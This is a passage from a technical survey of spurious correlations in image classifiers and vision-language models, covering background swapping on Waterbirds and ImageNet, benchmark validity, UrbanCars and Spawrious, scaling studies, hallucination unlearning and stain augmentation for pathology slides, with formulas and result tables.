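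The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, which may explain why group DRO did worse than in earlier studies.

| Method | All training images | No mismatched birds in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' method (2021) | 85.7% | 79.1% |
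| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

The performance of last-layer retraining fell furthest, even though ERM networks trained on such data recognise birds well. Without mismatched birds to learn from, the new last layer is not trained to rely on the bird more than the background. Chang and colleagues' method held up much better because it also edits the images, training the network to recognise a bird with new surroundings and to become less confident when the bird is missing.

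Large pretrained models did not solve the problem by themselves. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, reached 70.6% when told to ignore the background.

Background swapping is close to a literal invariance specification. Instead of group labels, it requires a few hundred marked images and the knowledge that the background is irrelevant. It wouldn't help with classifying hair colour in CelebA, because the cues to a person's sex are in the face, not the background.

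Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, make the representation ignore backgrounds before training the classifier on the biased data. They start from image-text models, whose representations of a scene are nearly the sum of an object part and a background part. They tested this on 300,000 composite pictures by comparing the direction of each picture's representation with that of the sum of its parts. The average similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was about 0.9 for SigLIP 2 and 0.8 for CLIP, but no more than 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels.

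If the parts add up, averaging can remove the information about the background. Zaazou and Thomas paste one bird onto K random backgrounds and average the K representations:

a ≈ v_bird + (1/K) Σₖ v_background,k.

As K grows, the second term approaches the average of all backgrounds. This average is the same for every bird, so it says nothing about the label. The result, a, becomes the target for that bird. They then train the image network to give the bird this same representation on any background, by minimising

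1 − cos(f(x), a),

where f(x) is the network's representation of a picture x of the bird, and cos is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Finally, they freeze the network and train a linear classifier on Waterbirds with ERM.

Zaazou and Thomas report worst-group accuracy above 90% even when the background matched the bird in every training and validation image. A control network trained as an ordinary classifier on the same composite pictures did worse. The averaged targets also matter. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with one arbitrary direction per class, the network still scored 90.2% on artificial pictures, but worst-group accuracy fell to as low as 11.7% on real-world tests.

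The 100% correlation applies only to the last stage. The network was pretrained on pictures of birds against random backgrounds, which came from the same two collections that Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds. The method therefore still needs images that break the correlation, but someone can make them before knowing the final task. Zaazou and Thomas report that 50 cut-out objects were enough for nearly the best results.

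In another of their tests, the classifier has to predict a person's sex, which a hair-colour classifier must ignore. The spurious attribute is the setting, with women in kitchens and men on construction sites.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

A method that does well on Waterbirds may do badly on other benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods on several benchmarks. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied surroundings. Across all the methods, Waterbirds scores were only mildly correlated with CelebA scores and were negatively correlated with NICO++ scores.

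Bell and colleagues argue that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions:

- Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group scores.
- The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

To decide which benchmarks pose a similar problem, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one network with ERM and another with the groups reweighted, then compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels of the worst group's test images:

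K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ERM network) ].

If K is large, discouraging the network from using the correlation helps the worst group a lot. If K is near zero or negative, something else makes the task hard. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++.

This explains part of the disagreement. A method that corrects for a spurious correlation has little to correct on NICO++, so a poor result there doesn't show that the method fails at its purpose. Waterbirds and CelebA both met the three conditions. ImageNetBG, a benchmark for backgrounds in ImageNet photographs, met none of them, because ordinary training did about equally well on all its groups.

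Waterbirds' good result on the last condition should be treated with some caution, because Bell and colleagues included Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, among the benchmarks for comparison. Citybirds has the same K as Waterbirds and ranks methods similarly, which probably improved both benchmarks' scores.

Idrissi and colleagues had suggested another reason why rankings differ. On a text benchmark, group DRO beat balancing by more than eight points, although the two methods were about equal on birds and faces. The spurious cue in the text, a word such as "never", occurs in only a small share of the sentences. Balancing removes the correlation completely, but it requires discarding most of the data or stopping training early. Group DRO can make a smaller correction when the correlation does less harm.

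Bell and colleagues recommend that users calculate K for their own data and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their tests, this way of choosing did best or tied for best on five of eight data sets, but it never beat the next-best way by more than about one percentage point. It also requires group labels, which many users don't have.

Bell and colleagues also object to any use of CelebA, even though it passes their tests. Its sex attribute is a yes-or-no judgement by an outside annotator. They argue that building a benchmark on it reinforces views of gender that can harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. The same objection applies to Zaazou and Thomas's test with kitchens and construction sites, but not to Waterbirds.

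## Backgrounds, objects and watermarks: several spurious cues at once

The methods for Waterbirds and CelebA start from one known spurious attribute. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and nobody has listed the attributes that predict each class but are irrelevant to the task. Without such a list, a developer can't sort the images into groups, measure worst-group accuracy or say which changes a classifier must ignore. Even a complete list would be hard to use, because two labels and ten yes-or-no attributes make 2,048 groups, most of which would contain few images or none.

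Someone therefore has to find the cues first. One way is to suspect a general kind of cue, such as backgrounds, and test for it across many classes at once. Another is to look inside a trained network for anything that raises a class's score and ask a person to identify it.

### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) took the first approach. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images each. A program then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

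Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background damages the image, which could lower accuracy whatever the background shows. To allow for this, Xiao and colleagues compared two sets of pasted images. The backgrounds in one set came from other photographs of the same class, and those in the other set came from photographs of random classes. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures the effect of a misleading background. The table gives the results for two ResNet-50s.

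| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Difference between the last two | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Without the control images, the first network would seem to lose 20 points to misleading backgrounds, but only six of those points depend on the background's class. The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, yet one relies on backgrounds much more than the other, and Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why. Training with finer classes reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same nine classes barely changed it.

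Average accuracy on random backgrounds also hides the worst cases. For 87.5% of the objects, a search found a background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background could make it classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

Training on objects with random backgrounds largely removed the network's dependence on the background. Accuracy rose by 17.3 points on random backgrounds and fell to 15% on backgrounds alone, close to the 11% expected from guessing. But the network became less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is often a useful clue. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use it too, especially when an object is blurred, so this loss of accuracy matters in some applications.

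### Finding the bird feeder

Replacing an image's background can't show which part of the background a classifier relies on, or reveal cues outside it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for specific cues in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make a network predict the class. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful feature if the network labels a feeder with no birds "hummingbird", but not if it only makes the network more confident about a hummingbird that is there, since people use context in the same way.

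Their method starts from the network's score for a class k, which is a weighted sum of the activations φⱼ(x) in the layer before the last:

f_k(x) = Σⱼ w_kj φⱼ(x) + b_k.

They collect the individual terms w_kj φⱼ(x) for every training image of the class, then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these images differ most. This rewrites the score as

f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + a constant,

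where α_l(x) is the contribution of component l. For hummingbirds, one component was high in photographs with a feeder. A feeder was visible in 15% of the training images, and part of one in another 15%.

A person then has to find out what each component represents:

1. Starting from a plain grey image, a program makes limited changes that raise α_l as much as possible.
2. From the 128 components that vary most, it selects the ten whose generated images give the network the most confidence in the class.
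3. A person looks at each generated image, the five training images with the highest α_l, and heatmaps of the regions responsible.
4. The person marks the component as spurious if the pictures consistently show something other than the class object and the heatmaps mostly highlight that thing.

The first step requires a network trained to resist small pixel changes, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. Checking one class took about 45 seconds, and checking all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 spurious features remained across 233 classes.

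Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether a cue alone makes a network predict a class by searching OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures that contain the cue but not the object. They found feeders that four different networks all labelled "hummingbird", graffiti that all four labelled "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves that all four labelled "koala". The networks labelled two of the feeder pictures "hummingbird" even though the pictures contained bees and "bee" is an ImageNet class.

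Accuracy on the ImageNet test set can miss such errors. An empty feeder belongs to none of the classes, so the test set would not normally include one. Other cues cause errors on the test set because two classes share them. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains but are more common with fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat".

Neuhaus and colleagues then selected 100 cues and collected 75 photographs of each to make a test set called Spurious ImageNet. It measures the probability that a network gives a real photograph of a class a higher score for that class than a picture of the cue alone. A value of 1 means that the network always ranks the real photograph higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For flagpoles, the robust network used in the search had a value of only 0.279, so it usually gave a flag without a pole a higher flagpole score than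 an actual flagpole.

They also tested a repair, SpuFix, that needs no retraining. It removes the positive contributions of the spurious components S_k from the score:

f_k(x) − Σ over l in S_k of max(α_l(x), 0).

For other networks, the method finds the direction in the network's own activations that varies most closely with each spurious component and removes that direction's contribution instead. The table gives the average scores over all 100 cues.

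| Network | Training data | Original | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2 billion captioned web images, then ImageNet | 0.879 | 0.884 |

SpuFix helped the robust network most, but lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. Part of the drop came from photographs of balance beams and pucks in which the object was often outside the cropped image, so the network had been using spurious cues to classify them correctly.

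Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, helped the ConvNeXt-L much more than SpuFix did. In that collection, "flag", "bird feeder" and "eucalyptus" are separate classes, so a network has to learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. Pretraining on the web images helped less, even though there were far more of them.

These scores overstate how often a network would fail on an arbitrary picture of a feeder, because a picture entered the test set only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it. As a check, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 30 pictures of cues for three classes without filtering them through any network. The robust network gave the spurious answer for 21 of them before SpuFix and for seven after it.

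### Removing one cue can strengthen another

A photograph often contains several spurious cues, and correcting for one changes how much a network relies on the rest. The small linear model used earlier to explain gradient starvation shows why. Suppose a classifier has to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, always match the car. The background and the object each give a signal of strength 2, and the car gives a signal of strength 1. All three weights start at zero, so each cue's share of the total score is proportional to the square of its signal, or 4:4:1.

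A developer notices the background problem and gives every car a random background. The background's weight then stays at zero, but the object still matches the label every time. The table shows the results at training time 100.

| | Background and object both match the label | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Score from background | 3.02 | 0 |
| Score from object | 3.02 | 4.96 |
| Score from car | 0.76 | 1.24 |
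| Answer when only the background is misleading | Correct | Correct |
| Answer when only the object is misleading | Correct | Wrong |
| Answer when both are misleading | Wrong | Wrong |

Before the correction, a misleading object couldn't change the answer because the background and the car together outweighed it. The correction increases the car's influence but increases the object's more, so a misleading object now changes every answer.

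Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this effect with trained networks in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Their benchmark, UrbanCars, contains composite pictures of city and country cars, each with a city or country background and a city or country object beside it. The eight resulting groups let researchers measure accuracy when only the background is misleading, only the object is, or both are. Li and colleagues found that methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduced reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on the other.

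A method that balances groups defined only by car and background can have this effect, because it leaves the link between car and object in place. Balancing all eight groups would break both links, but it requires labels for both cues and would not remove a third cue that nobody had noticed.

Their other test, ImageNet-W, uses a cue that few people would have thought to list, a watermark in Chinese characters that appears on many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons. Adding a similar transparent watermark to ordinary test photographs lowered the accuracy of nearly every model tested and made "carton" a more common answer. The rise in "carton" answers is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the drop in accuracy, because a watermark also covers part of the picture, which could itself cause errors.

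The difficult part was discovering that the watermark affected the classifier's answers. Once that is known, the invariance is simple to specify. If t is a program that adds the watermark to an image x, the classifier f must satisfy f(t(x)) = f(x). Checking this requires no generative model or group labels.

### Four dogs and six backgrounds

UrbanCars varies the number of cues in each picture, while *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) varies how one kind of cue, the background, relates to the labels. Its 152,064 pictures show four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery. The researchers generated them with Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, and used a captioning model to check that each picture showed a dog.

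In the "one-to-one" tests, each breed has its own typical background in training and another breed's typical background in the test. In the "many-to-many" tests, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share two more, and the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds in the test. The table shows the pairings in the versions labelled hard.

| Breed | One-to-one: typical training background | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
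|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |

Both kinds of test have two training environments. In the one-to-one version, each breed's typical background appears in 97% of its pictures in one environment and 87% in the other, and the rest show a beach. IRM uses this kind of change between environments.

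The many-to-many version gives no such signal about the pairs. In both environments, every dog on a beach or in snow is a bulldog or a dachshund. A classifier that used this rule to narrow down the breed would make no mistakes in training but would be wrong about every dog in the test.

The next table gives test accuracy for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. CORAL trains a network so that the averages and correlations of its internal features match between environments. CausIRL, a related method, compares mixtures of features from different environments.

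| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 68.0% | 77.5% |
| CausIRL | 80.4% | 68.9% | 77.2% |

All the methods scored 98–99% on new pictures with the training backgrounds. ERM's errors depended on the background; for example, it mistook bulldogs on mountains for dachshunds, the breed usually shown on mountains in training.

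CORAL's advantage in the one-to-one test makes sense. The breeds are equally common in both environments but the backgrounds are not, so matching the features discourages the classifier from using the background. In the many-to-many test, a feature that records only "beach or snow" is equally common in both environments, so matching doesn't discourage its use.

The rankings are less stable than they look in the table. MMD-AAE, another method that matches features, had the best average with the smaller ResNet-18 (71.9%) but one of the worst with the ResNet-50 (70.2%). Lynch and colleagues had no theoretical basis for the difficulty levels and set them by how badly ERM did. With the ResNet-50, though, ERM scored lower on the medium many-to-many test than on the hard one.

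### Classifying without training images

Billions of web images contain many more combinations of object and background than any of these data sets, so training on them might remove the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public image-text models in July 2026. The models came from 16 families, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters.

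The study used zero-shot classification, in which the model gets no training images for the task. It compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of short class descriptions and picks the class with the closest match.

For UrbanCars, the descriptions were phrases such as "a photo of a sedan car" for city cars and "a photo of a jeep car" for country cars. The word "urban" would have been a poor choice because it also describes the background. Zero-shot classification directly exposes the associations a model has picked up from the web, because no later training stage corrects them.

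Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by design features such as size, and separately by accuracy, then used rank correlation to measure how well the two orders agreed. They used worst-group accuracy for CelebA and UrbanCars. A correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they have no overall tendency to agree or disagree.

| Property of the model | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
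|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models tend to be better at recognising ImageNet classes, but model size barely predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy also predicts it poorly. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2% respectively in their worst UrbanCars groups.

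The weak correlation with model size on UrbanCars depends partly on the wording of the descriptions. When Sarridis and colleagues used the 80 standard ImageNet sentence templates, it rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still far below the 0.68 on ImageNet.

### Does a larger model do worse?

All these correlations are observational. Large models are often newer, and often differ from small ones in training data and image resolution. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of models that differed only in size, with the same family, training data, resolution and patch size. They compared every pair within each set, 26 pairs in total.

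| Effect of a larger model | Average change | Comparisons in which accuracy rose | Comparisons in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | −0.6 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | −4.2 points | 12 | 13 |

The average loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that increasing a model's size makes it do worse. The individual changes range from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35.2, and the 26 comparisons reuse the same 29 models, so they aren't independent. The average loss also comes from one group of models. In the nine comparisons between SigLIP or SigLIP 2 models, the larger model did worse by 14.9 points on average, while in the other 17 it did better by an average of 1.5 points.

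In all five sets, moving from the "base" to the "large" SigLIP model lowered worst-group accuracy by between 10.4 and 48 points. A larger model therefore seems to improve ImageNet accuracy reliably, but it may raise or lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

Something other than the background or the object can also cause a low worst-group score. If a model gives every picture a slightly higher score for the city-car descriptions, it will misclassify many country cars in any setting. Sarridis and colleagues' results by type of conflict are therefore more informative. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where both cues matched the car, 0.49 where the background conflicted, 0.25 where the object conflicted and 0.16 where both did. Larger models tended to do somewhat better even on the hardest pictures, but the tendency was much stronger where the surroundings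 helped. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.61 on all four types of picture.

### Does curated data help?

Many pictures in web collections have captions that don't describe them, so a collection may be curated, meaning filtered or rebalanced, before training. Sarridis and colleagues report that curated data improve worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. This figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7%, and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size, averaged 54.1%. The two averages cover different models, so the difference may be partly due to architecture or training method.

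Other pairs in the same results show no such gain:

| Collections of similar size | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-1B (unfiltered) | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| DataComp-1B (filtered from the same pool) | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| LAION-2B (loosely filtered) | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| DFN-2B (filtered by a trained network) | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |

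These averages also come from different sets of models, but they suggest that filtering for a good match between image and caption needn't help on UrbanCars. Such a filter may keep a picture of a pickup truck with a cow in it, because the picture can still match its caption. Sarridis and colleagues also compared collections within seven sets of models, each set sharing an architecture, and the larger and curated collections tended to do better. This is stronger evidence than the 25-point difference, though the effect varied with the architecture.

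Smaller patches also helped on UrbanCars. With everything else fixed, models that divide an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels scored 6.8 points higher than models with patches of 32 by 32, and did better in six of seven comparisons. On CelebA, the larger patches were slightly better on average. Classifying a close-up of a face probably depends less on small details than classifying a street scene with a car and another object.

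### Whose unusual backgrounds?

CounterAnimal (2024), an earlier test on real photographs, also showed that models trained on web-scale data still relied on backgrounds. It contains animals on common backgrounds, such as a polar bear on snow, and on less common ones, such as grass. CLIP models were clearly less accurate on the less common backgrounds. Networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy, even though they had learned from far fewer images.

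This seems to contradict Neuhaus and colleagues, whose ConvNeXt-L did better after pretraining on web images. But the two tests contain different cues. Neuhaus and colleagues found their cues in a network trained on ImageNet, so their pictures are hardest for networks that learned ImageNet's associations. CounterAnimal concentrates on backgrounds that mislead models trained on web data. A model can therefore look robust because a test was built around another model's shortcuts, and a comparison between two models is fair only if the test includes cues from both models' training data.

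### Assistants that report missing objects

Multimodal assistants answer questions about images in words. A spurious cue can cause them to hallucinate, or report an object that isn't in the picture. For example, an assistant shown a table laid for dinner might report a fork when there is none.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate such errors from ordinary ones, and tests it on LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. In one version, a program prompts the model with "Is there a fork in the image?", then repeats the question after removing the fork. If the answer is still "yes", the surroundings were enough to produce it.

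Another version uses a language model to suggest objects or scenes that often accompany the target, and a detector to find them in photographs. This sorts the photographs into four groups:

| | Typical surroundings | Other surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | Kept for testing | Model should keep saying "yes" |
| Object absent | Model should stop saying "yes" | Kept for testing |

Two of the groups are useful for training because the object and its surroundings point to different answers. The method, called PURGE, then adjusts part of the model by minimising

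L = L_retain + λ L_forget,

where L_retain preserves correct answers on one group, L_forget lowers the probability of the unwanted answers on the other, and λ sets the balance. If training only pushed the unwanted answers down, it could damage the rest of the model. One variant therefore compares each answer's probability with its original value and pushes hardest on those that have fallen least.

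The August 2026 paper reports that PURGE reduced hallucinations in all three assistants while mostly preserving their general performance. These are open models with seven to nine billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how the largest commercial assistants behave. *Partition-Aware Unlearning* also requires the user to name the target object, and it corrects only for surroundings that a language model lists or a detector can recognise.

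*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether several existing explanation methods, which highlight the words and image regions behind an answer, could reveal a shortcut. It used two models with the same architecture, which answered questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as whether any red square was to the left of a blue circle. One model learned from grids in which red squares appeared only in the correct region, so it could answer by looking for any red square and ignoring the blue circle. The other learned from grids with red squares elsewhere too, so it had to check positions.

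Both models were almost perfectly accurate on their own kind of grid, but widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish between them. This failure is more worrying because the grids are much simpler than photographs, and Belsare and colleagues knew exactly which objects a correct explanation should highlight.

### Comparing the top results with the whole collection

PURGE needs a target object, and the component method of Neuhaus and colleagues needs classes and training images. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that needs none of these. It applies to image search, where a model ranks images by their similarity to a query such as "person" and there is often no correct answer to compare with.

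SPELUNKA writes a caption for every image and uses a language model to extract the things each caption mentions, such as "smiling" or "tie". It then compares how often each thing appears in the top results with how often it appears in the whole collection:

Δ = share among the top results − share in the whole collection.

If 40% of the faces in a collection are smiling but 60% of the top results for "person" are smiling, Δ is 20 points. The method reports a difference only if it remains clearly above or below zero when recalculated on 1,000 random resamples of the collection.

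The captions contain mistakes, but these need not change the direction of a result. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile in a share a of the images that have one, and wrongly mentions one in a share b of the rest. The measured difference is then, on average,

Δ_measured = (a − b) Δ_true.

With a = 70% and b = 10%, the true difference of 20 points becomes 12. The sign stays correct as long as a is greater than b. This assumes that the captioning model makes the same kinds of mistakes in the top results as in the rest of the collection. If it detects smiles more reliably in the well-lit portraits that the search model also ranks highly, the formula no longer holds.

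On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, AIMV2's top results for "person" over-represented images captioned "Asian woman" (by 18.7 points), "Asian man" (16.9) and "smiling" (12.3). In a large CLIP model's top results, smiles were 8.7 points less common than in the collection. To check that these associations came from the models and not just from FairFace, Parent and colleagues repeated the search on another set of faces, UTKFace. The direction was the same for 14 of the 15 associations they could compare. The exception was the under-representation of smiles in CLIP's results.

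A person still has to judge each association on the list. AIMV2 associated the query "good" with smiling faces, which Parent and colleagues treat as a bias to remove, but the same association would be correct for the query "happy person".

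## Stain colour and coloured patches in medical images

Some spurious cues come from the way an image is produced. A laboratory dyes a slice of tissue before scanning it, and a photograph of a mole may show a coloured patch on the skin beside it. Neither the shade of the dye nor the patch is a sign of disease, but both can predict the label in a training set. Because these cues are known in advance, people can write an invariance specification for them, which is a set of permitted colour changes for tissue and can be a map of the pixels to ignore for skin.

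### Tissue slides from five hospitals

Tissue is nearly transparent under a microscope, so laboratories dye it. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's procedure and on the scanner.

Camelyon17 is a collection of scanned lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. WILDS, a set of benchmarks whose test data come from sources absent from training, includes a version of it. The classifier labels each tile, a small square of a slide, as containing a tumour or not. Each hospital is an environment. Three supply the training tiles, a fourth supplies tiles for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies the test tiles. The two labels are equally common, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

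Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, trained a network on this task 20 times with ERM. Its average accuracy was 89.3% on new tiles from the training hospitals and 65.2% at the unseen hospital. The standard error at the unseen hospital was 2.6 points, so individual runs typically differed from the average by about 12 points. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of how well a method works at a new hospital.

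### Normalising the stain or varying it

Stain normalisation converts every image to one standard appearance before the classifier sees it. *Domain Adaptive Cascade R-CNN for MItosis DOmain Generalization (MIDOG) Challenge* (2021) uses two common methods. Reinhard normalisation gives each colour channel the average and spread of a target image:

new value = target average + (old value − image average) × (target spread / image spread).

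Vahadane normalisation estimates the colours of the dyes in an image and the amount of each dye at every pixel. It then redraws the image with the same amounts of dye, but in the dye colours of a target image.

Matching averages can remove real differences. A tile full of closely packed nuclei contains more haematoxylin than a tile of loose tissue, whichever laboratory dyed it, but Reinhard normalisation makes the two look more alike. The MIDOG paper adds that converting all training images to one style may not prepare a model for a stain it has never seen. Its remedy is to choose the normalisation method and the target at random for each training image, which turns normalisation into augmentation.

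Stain colour jitter, the augmentation that Gao and colleagues use, varies the amounts of dye directly:

1. Take the logarithm of each pixel's brightness in red, green and blue. Each extra unit of dye absorbs the same share of the remaining light, so on this scale the effects of the dyes add up.
2. Convert the three values into an amount of haematoxylin, an amount of eosin and a remainder.
3. Multiply each of these by a random number close to 1 and add a small random number, using the same random numbers for the whole tile.
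4. Convert the result back into red, green and blue, and keep the label.

If a spot lets through 50% of the red light, for example, 10% more dye reduces this to 0.5^1.1, or about 47%. A nucleus that contains more haematoxylin than its neighbours still does afterwards, because the whole tile changes in the same way. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023), which uses the same technique, describes it as randomising the average stain level of an image while leaving the other information intact.

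A generative model can also learn the variation from images. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) presents one called HistAuGAN, which separates tissue structure from stain, as AdvMix separates the coarse and fine styles of a face. On tumour tiles from Camelyon17, augmenting with HistAuGAN gave better results at every unseen hospital than ordinary changes of hue, saturation and brightness. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, also varied less between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ordinary colour changes and 0.22 for geometric changes alone.

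### Changing only what doesn't bear on the diagnosis

Hospitals differ in more than their stains. In two of the three training hospitals in Camelyon17, most patients had cancer at an earlier stage, while nearly half of those in the third had a later stage. The stage affects what a tumour looks like, so some features that vary between hospitals are useful evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore sort features by two questions:

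| | Similar in all hospitals | Varies between hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to find tumours at new hospitals | General appearance of tumour cells | Tumour features linked to the cancer's stage |
| Doesn't help | Orientation of the tile | Stain colour |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping an image tile, changes only features like its orientation. Domain-invariant augmentation tries to randomise everything that varies between hospitals, including the useful features. Targeted augmentation randomises only the stain.

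Gao and colleagues compare the three in a linear model with unlimited data from each of D training hospitals. Let E be the extra error of a model that ignores every feature that varies between hospitals. Domain-invariant augmentation has an expected extra error of exactly E, however many hospitals contribute. For ordinary training, with or without generic augmentation, the expected extra error is at least

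E × (1 − D/p),

where p is the number of features that vary between hospitals and is larger than D. In their simulations, 5 useful and 500 spurious features vary, so even with 50 hospitals the bound is 90% of E. With targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(D)/D, because the model only has to learn about the useful features.

This last result requires about 30 training hospitals even if only one useful feature varies. Camelyon17 has three, so the theory explains the idea but doesn't predict the results on that dataset. The table gives the experimental results, with standard errors for the unseen hospital.

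| Training method | Training hospitals | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.3% | 65.2% ± 2.6 |
| IRM | 88.0% | 62.4% ± 3.1 |
| CORAL | 92.3% | 62.3% ± 3.0 |
| DANN | 86.1% | 64.5% ± 1.9 |
| LISA | 91.0% | 73.6% ± 1.4 |
| RandAugment | 94.9% | 75.3% ± 1.7 |
| Stain colour jitter | 96.7% | 90.5% ± 0.9 |

DANN trains the representation so that a second network can't predict from it which hospital a tile came from. LISA blends tiles with the same label from different hospitals, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen general-purpose transformations to each image.

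Stain colour jitter removed nearly three quarters of ERM's errors at the unseen hospital. The methods that penalise differences between environments (IRM, CORAL and DANN) were no better than ERM, and the differences among these four are within the margin of error. Jitter had an advantage because it is designed around the knowledge that stain colour is the problem, while those methods are given only the hospital of each tile. IRM also has too few environments to identify the stain, because three hospitals can differ in far more than three ways.

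Not every augmentation helped. CutMix scored 60.9% at the unseen hospital. Gao and colleagues suggest that combining parts of different tiles can damage useful features by mixing their cell structures.

Pretraining also made a large difference. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the same tiles, accuracy at the unseen hospital was 96.0% without stain colour jitter and 97.1% with it. For this task, using a large pretrained model closed most of the gap without training it specifically to ignore the stain.

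### Do large pathology models still encode the hospital?

Pathology now has foundation models, large networks pretrained on many tissue images. Developers reuse them for different tasks, often by training a small classifier on the model's representation. If that representation contains information about which hospital an image came from, every classifier built on it could use the hospital as a shortcut.

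de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models. They used 2,000 tiles from five medical centres and five types of cancer, each in a different organ. A simple classifier trained on the representation of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the type of cancer with only 83.0%.

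They also introduced a robustness index. For each tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar representations, then divided two totals over the whole data set:

R = (neighbours with the same type of cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre).

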